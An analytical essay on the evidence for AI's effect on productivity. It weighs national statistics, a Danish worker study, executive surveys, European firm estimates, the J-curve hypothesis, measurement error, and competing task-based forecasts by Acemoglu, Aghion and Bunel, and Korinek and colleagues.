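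In July 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that AI had added roughly 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year (interview in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). Four months earlier, the Bureau had raised its estimate of average productivity growth over roughly the same period from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, that revision adds up to about 1.2 points, more than twice what Furman attributed to AI. Part of the revision came from adding a new quarter of data, and the rest from finding that people had worked fewer hours than the Bureau first thought.

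Booms and slumps also affect output per hour. When demand rises, firms often get more out of their existing staff before they hire anyone. AI has caused such a boom through spending on data centres and rising share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that these have together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If hours rose only in line with employment, output per hour would be about 0.3% higher even if AI had not improved anybody's work. The effect would be smaller if existing staff also worked longer, as they may have, but it is large enough to confuse with a 0.5-point contribution from using AI.

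Weak hiring makes the figures even harder to interpret. If output stays the same, fewer hours worked mean more output per hour. But Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reports that a lack of hiring may be holding productivity back. One possible reason is that fewer people can move to firms where they would produce more.

The timing of recent growth doesn't point to AI either. CME Group lists productivity growth of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, and the Bureau has since lowered the last figure to 2.1%. Growth was fastest in 2024, when models were much weaker than in 2025 and fewer firms used them. Something else may have slowed growth in 2025 while AI was raising it, but nobody could tell from these numbers alone when AI became useful.

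### Danish workers and their pay

Records of individual workers avoid much of this noise. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots looked useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The researchers compared how users and similar non-users fared before and after ChatGPT came out.

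*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the first version of the study, reported that chatbots saved users 2.8% of their working hours on average. Between 64% and 90% of users saved some time, depending on the occupation. Yet the study detected no change in users' pay or recorded hours, and its estimates ruled out average effects above 1%. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), follows the records for another six months, to December 2024, and rules out effects above 2%.

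These results fit dilution better than cancellation. Most users in every occupation reported saving time, and a chatbot could produce the average saving by halving the time needed for about two and a quarter hours of work a week. Cancellation is still possible because the estimates for single occupations were much less precise. The first version generally ruled out only pay changes above 6%, so it could have missed a 3% rise in one occupation and a 3% fall in another. The time savings are also workers' own estimates, and developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

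The lack of an effect on pay is weak evidence about productivity. The study would have detected a rise in pay as large as users' reported time savings. But if employers passed on only a third of a 2.8% gain, pay would rise by about 0.9%, which neither version of the study can rule out. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that workers received only 3% to 7% of the gain in higher pay. Recorded hours aren't much more informative, because 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Whether their employers produced more depends on how useful those tasks were, and the researchers had no financial data on the firms after 2022.

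Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupations, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers. Too few users changed occupations to affect the average for all users, so the average could be hiding a large gain from chatbots. But people often change jobs because the new one pays more, so chatbots may have caused little of the faster growth.

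The reported saving is much smaller than the gains above 15% in several experiments. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the experiments covered the occupations where chatbots help most, and that few workers get the support that participants in an experiment do. Imas also notes that experimenters often tell people to use the tool and train them for the task. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own and offered training, 28% of workers used one every day and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Where employers did none of this, about 7% used one daily. Employers with the most suitable work may have invested most, so training and encouragement may not explain the whole difference. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours, even among daily users.

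### What firms report

Executives can see their firm's sales as well as its wage bill. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives thought it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. A small percentage reported gains.

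This looks like dilution across firms. If the remaining 11% were of average size and had all gained 5%, productivity across the whole sample would have risen by only 0.55%. Light use is a plausible reason. The executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using AI, so even if it doubled their speed during that time, they would save less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Their staff may use it more, but nothing in the survey suggests that most firms had reorganised their work around it.

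However, an executive who reports "no effect" may have missed a real effect. Sales per employee also change with prices, demand and hiring, so a 1% gain over three years would be almost impossible to pick out. Gains and losses that cancel out within a firm would be just as hard to notice. If total sales per employee were flat, an executive might not realize that AI had sped up the marketing department and slowed down the lawyers.

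The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Those in the United States expected 2.25%, which is still only about 0.75 percentage points a year.

Iñaki Aldasoro and co-authors found a larger effect in Europe. They estimated that adopting AI raised firms' labour productivity by about 4% on average, and by more at firms that also invested in training. This is evidence of unequal gains rather than of cancellation or dilution, since the average among adopters was well above zero. The gain is diluted in the national total, which also includes firms that have not adopted AI. If adopters produce half of a country's output, a 4% gain for them raises national productivity by 2%, spread over the years the firms took to adopt.

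A 4% gain is hard to reconcile with the survey, because a chief executive should notice a gain that large. The estimate may be too high, since firms chose whether to adopt AI, and well-run firms may adopt early and also improve for other reasons. Executives may also credit AI's gains to a new manager or a good year. For now, the European result is a reason to doubt that AI has no effect on firms, but not a reliable estimate of what the average firm would gain by adopting it.

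### The dispute over the American totals

Federal Reserve staff have mostly concluded that AI's effect on national productivity is still small. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in growth probably comes from factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects later. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used AI more, but AI use explained little of the change in the national total.

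Soto and colleagues divided industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services) than in the others, but it had for years. They suggest watching whether the gap widens. A widening gap would be better evidence of AI's effect than the national total, because a change in hours or demand across the whole economy would affect both groups. The gap could still widen for reasons unrelated to AI.

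Erik Brynjolfsson disagreed in a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026). New figures had lowered the estimate of 2025 job growth by about 403,000, while GDP seemed to be growing strongly, with a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the preceding decade. He argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", as quoted by The Decoder.

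Brynjolfsson was right about hours. The next month, the Bureau lowered its count of hours worked and raised its productivity estimates for several earlier quarters. But the United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, so removing 403,000 raises output per job by only about 0.25%. The argument therefore depended mostly on output, which turned out to be weaker. The Bureau's revised figures put annualised growth in business output at 1.5% in the fourth quarter, and productivity growth for the year at 2.1%. Business output isn't the same as GDP, but a gap this large still undermines the 2.7% estimate.

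Analysts also compare growth with different baselines. *The Economist*, in an article reprinted by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimated growth of 1.9% for 2025 and compared it with a long-run average of about 2%. The official figure of 2.1% is clearly above Brynjolfsson's baseline of 1.4% but about the same as *The Economist*'s 2%. Neither comparison shows what growth would have been without AI.

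*The Economist* also cited Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But in Furman's newer simulation, data centres alone have raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because firms import roughly three quarters of what they buy for the centres, and imports don't add to GDP.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in statistics on jobs, productivity or inflation, according to Fortune (2026). Slok also saw none in the profit margins of large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, raised a similar objection, 冯 reports. By Mihov's calculations, the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 didn't come from total factor productivity, which then fell in 2026.

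Mihov's point is strong evidence against a general improvement in efficiency, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. If workers produce more because their employers bought them more computing power, the gain counts as capital deepening, even if the computers run AI. Mihov also spoke before the strong third quarter of 2026, though one strong quarter could easily be due to chance.

In July the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, told Congress that AI had made workers "a bit more productive", as Fortune (2026) reported. Furman's latest view, from 9 November, is also that AI has begun to raise productivity, though Furman calls the signs "debatable and not large". Furman's view seems about right, because studies of individual tasks make it unlikely that AI has contributed nothing, but the national figures can't confirm a contribution as small as the one Furman has in mind.

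### Computers as a precedent

In a 1993 review of research on computers, Brynjolfsson gave four possible explanations for a missing productivity gain: statisticians measured output and inputs badly, the gains would arrive late, some firms gained only what others lost, or managers used computers badly. Of the four, mismanagement is the closest to the idea that gains and losses cancel out in the average.

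Computers were also too small a part of the economy to show up clearly in national growth. This is less true of AI, because its builders spend much more. By Furman's figures, spending on data centres and their equipment has risen above its earlier trend by about 1.3% of GDP a year. If that investment earned a 20% return, each year's spending would add about 0.26% to national output. Brynjolfsson calculated in 1993 that the same return on computers added about 0.06 points a year. AI's contribution should therefore become visible sooner if the investment earns a good return, but it still takes years to distinguish a quarter of a point from ordinary revisions to the data.

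Heavy investment in AI doesn't mean that people use it much. Light use is the most directly supported explanation for a small total gain, since both executives and Danish workers reported it. It also explains why gains are large in experiments but small across the economy, even if both were measured correctly.

### Early losses and the J-curve

Brynjolfsson now prefers the productivity J-curve as an explanation. A new technology may require firms to train people and redesign their work, and statisticians count the hours this takes but not most of what it creates. Measured productivity falls at first and rises later, in a J shape.

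Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. Five of them then spend a year redesigning the firm around AI, and output falls to 95. Statisticians record a 5% fall in productivity, although the five have built something of lasting value. The next year they return to ordinary work, and the redesigned firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 16%, but the firm produces only 10% more than it did before the redesign. The statistics understate the firm's progress in the first year and overstate it in the second. A sudden jump in national productivity as firms start to benefit from such redesigns would therefore also overstate how fast AI was improving work.

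Losses at firms in their first year of using AI can cancel out gains at firms in their second. If all the firms started at the same size and twice as many are in their first year as in their second, their combined output is the same as before AI. Unlike the worker in the 40-hour week, a firm can't keep the gains and drop the losses, because it has to go through the first year to reach the second.

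Furman described something similar in the July interview. He said some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI and have nothing to show for it yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most firms barely use it, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. He expects the first two groups to catch up, and expects productivity to rise even if models stop improving. In this account, losses in the first group cancel some of the gains in the third, and the many firms that barely use AI dilute the average effect. This is an economist's impression rather than a count of firms.

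Better evidence of the dip comes from manufacturing, where Kristina McElheran and co-authors found early losses in firms that adopted AI. A Federal Reserve speech reprinted in World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* describes the same pattern of early losses followed by larger gains for firms that persist. But those gains exclude firms that gave up or closed after their own early losses, so they overstate what a firm should expect when it starts using AI.

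Humlum and Vestergaard think their Danish results fit the bottom of a J-curve, because employers were investing in training and new ways of working that hadn't yet affected pay or hours. Their results would look much the same if those investments never produced any gains. The survey of executives gives the theory little support, since nine in ten reported no effect on productivity rather than a loss, though the dip could be too small for them to notice. Slok's comment on the J-curve was "Maybe not". The theory is hard to refute because it predicts disappointing figures now and good ones at some unspecified date.

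AI could plausibly take a long time to show up in national productivity figures. Fortune reports that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that computers didn't show up in the figures until the late 1990s and early 2000s. Even then, the gains in American manufacturing came almost entirely from the industries that made computers. If AI follows the same pattern, national productivity could rise because AI companies become more productive, while most of their customers gain little.

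### Prices and rivals

Measurement errors could hide gains that have already occurred. Statisticians can't directly count what many service firms produce, so they estimate output from revenue and prices. Suppose a law firm uses AI to halve the price of a contract and writes 50% more of them. Its revenue falls by a quarter. If the statisticians miss the price cut, they record a 25% fall in output when it actually rose by 50%.

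The error can also occur when prices rise. Carollo and colleagues find that software has become more expensive, possibly in part because companies have added AI features. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they will count none of the improvement as output.

Mismeasurement is most likely in finance and professional services, where AI should help most. The steady gap between more and less exposed industries is therefore weaker evidence against an AI effect on productivity than it appears. But statisticians measured services badly before AI too. Mismeasurement can explain a small effect on growth only if the errors have grown enough to hide what AI has added, and none of the studies here establishes that they have.

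National figures would correctly leave out gains that firms take from competitors, but comparisons between firms would count them. If one shop uses AI to win customers from a similar shop next door, a study comparing the two will find twice the first shop's gain, even though their combined sales haven't changed. The European estimate of 4% could include some such gains. But they can't be the main reason the executives reported so little effect, because very few executives thought AI had raised their own firm's productivity.

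### Two forecasts from one formula

Forecasters face the opposite task of predicting the national total from the effects on tasks. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise American total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted 6.8% in the same year with the same formula, a simple version of Hulten's weighted sum:

$$\text{gain} \approx e \times p \times c \times l$$

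$e$ is the share of the economy made up of tasks AI could affect, $p$ is the share of those tasks that firms will find it profitable to automate, $c$ is the average saving on them, and $l$ is labour's share of their cost. The MIT Stone Center sets out the inputs side by side, along with three scenarios from a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, including Anthropic's Peter McCrory.

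| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these automated | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
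| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input, and because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate differences in the inputs produce a tenfold difference in the result. Raising only the share of work AI can help with, from 20% to 60%, increases Acemoglu's estimated gain from 0.66% to about 2%. Also using Aghion and Bunel's 50% for the share of that work firms will hand over increases it to 4.3%. The two estimates therefore differ mostly because of these two inputs, and less because of how well AI does the tasks it is given.

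AI can do far more now than it could in 2024, which supports a higher value for the first input. The second is harder to judge because most firms still use AI lightly, but a ten-year forecast shouldn't assume they will continue to. Acemoglu's total therefore looks low now, though current productivity data can't show whether it is.

The formula accounts for dilution. In Acemoglu's version, a 27% saving on some tasks becomes a gain of less than 1% for the economy because those tasks are a small part of it. The formula leaves out cancellation because it assumes that firms use AI only where it lowers costs. If firms also used AI for another 5% of the tasks it could affect, and it raised costs there by 27%, the losses would offset a little over a fifth of the gains and the total would fall from 0.66% to about 0.52%.

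The forecasts also differ in how long it would take to check them. Suppose annual productivity growth varies by about one percentage point around a trend that economists already know. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting increase of $d$ percentage points in annual growth, they would need about $(2.8/d)^2$ years of data. Detecting the increase would take about two years in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and 30 in their substantial one. It would take 17 years under Aghion and Bunel's forecast and about 1,600 under Acemoglu's.

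Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, rather than to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. An increase of that size would take about eight years to detect in the national figures, and longer if the trend without AI also changed.
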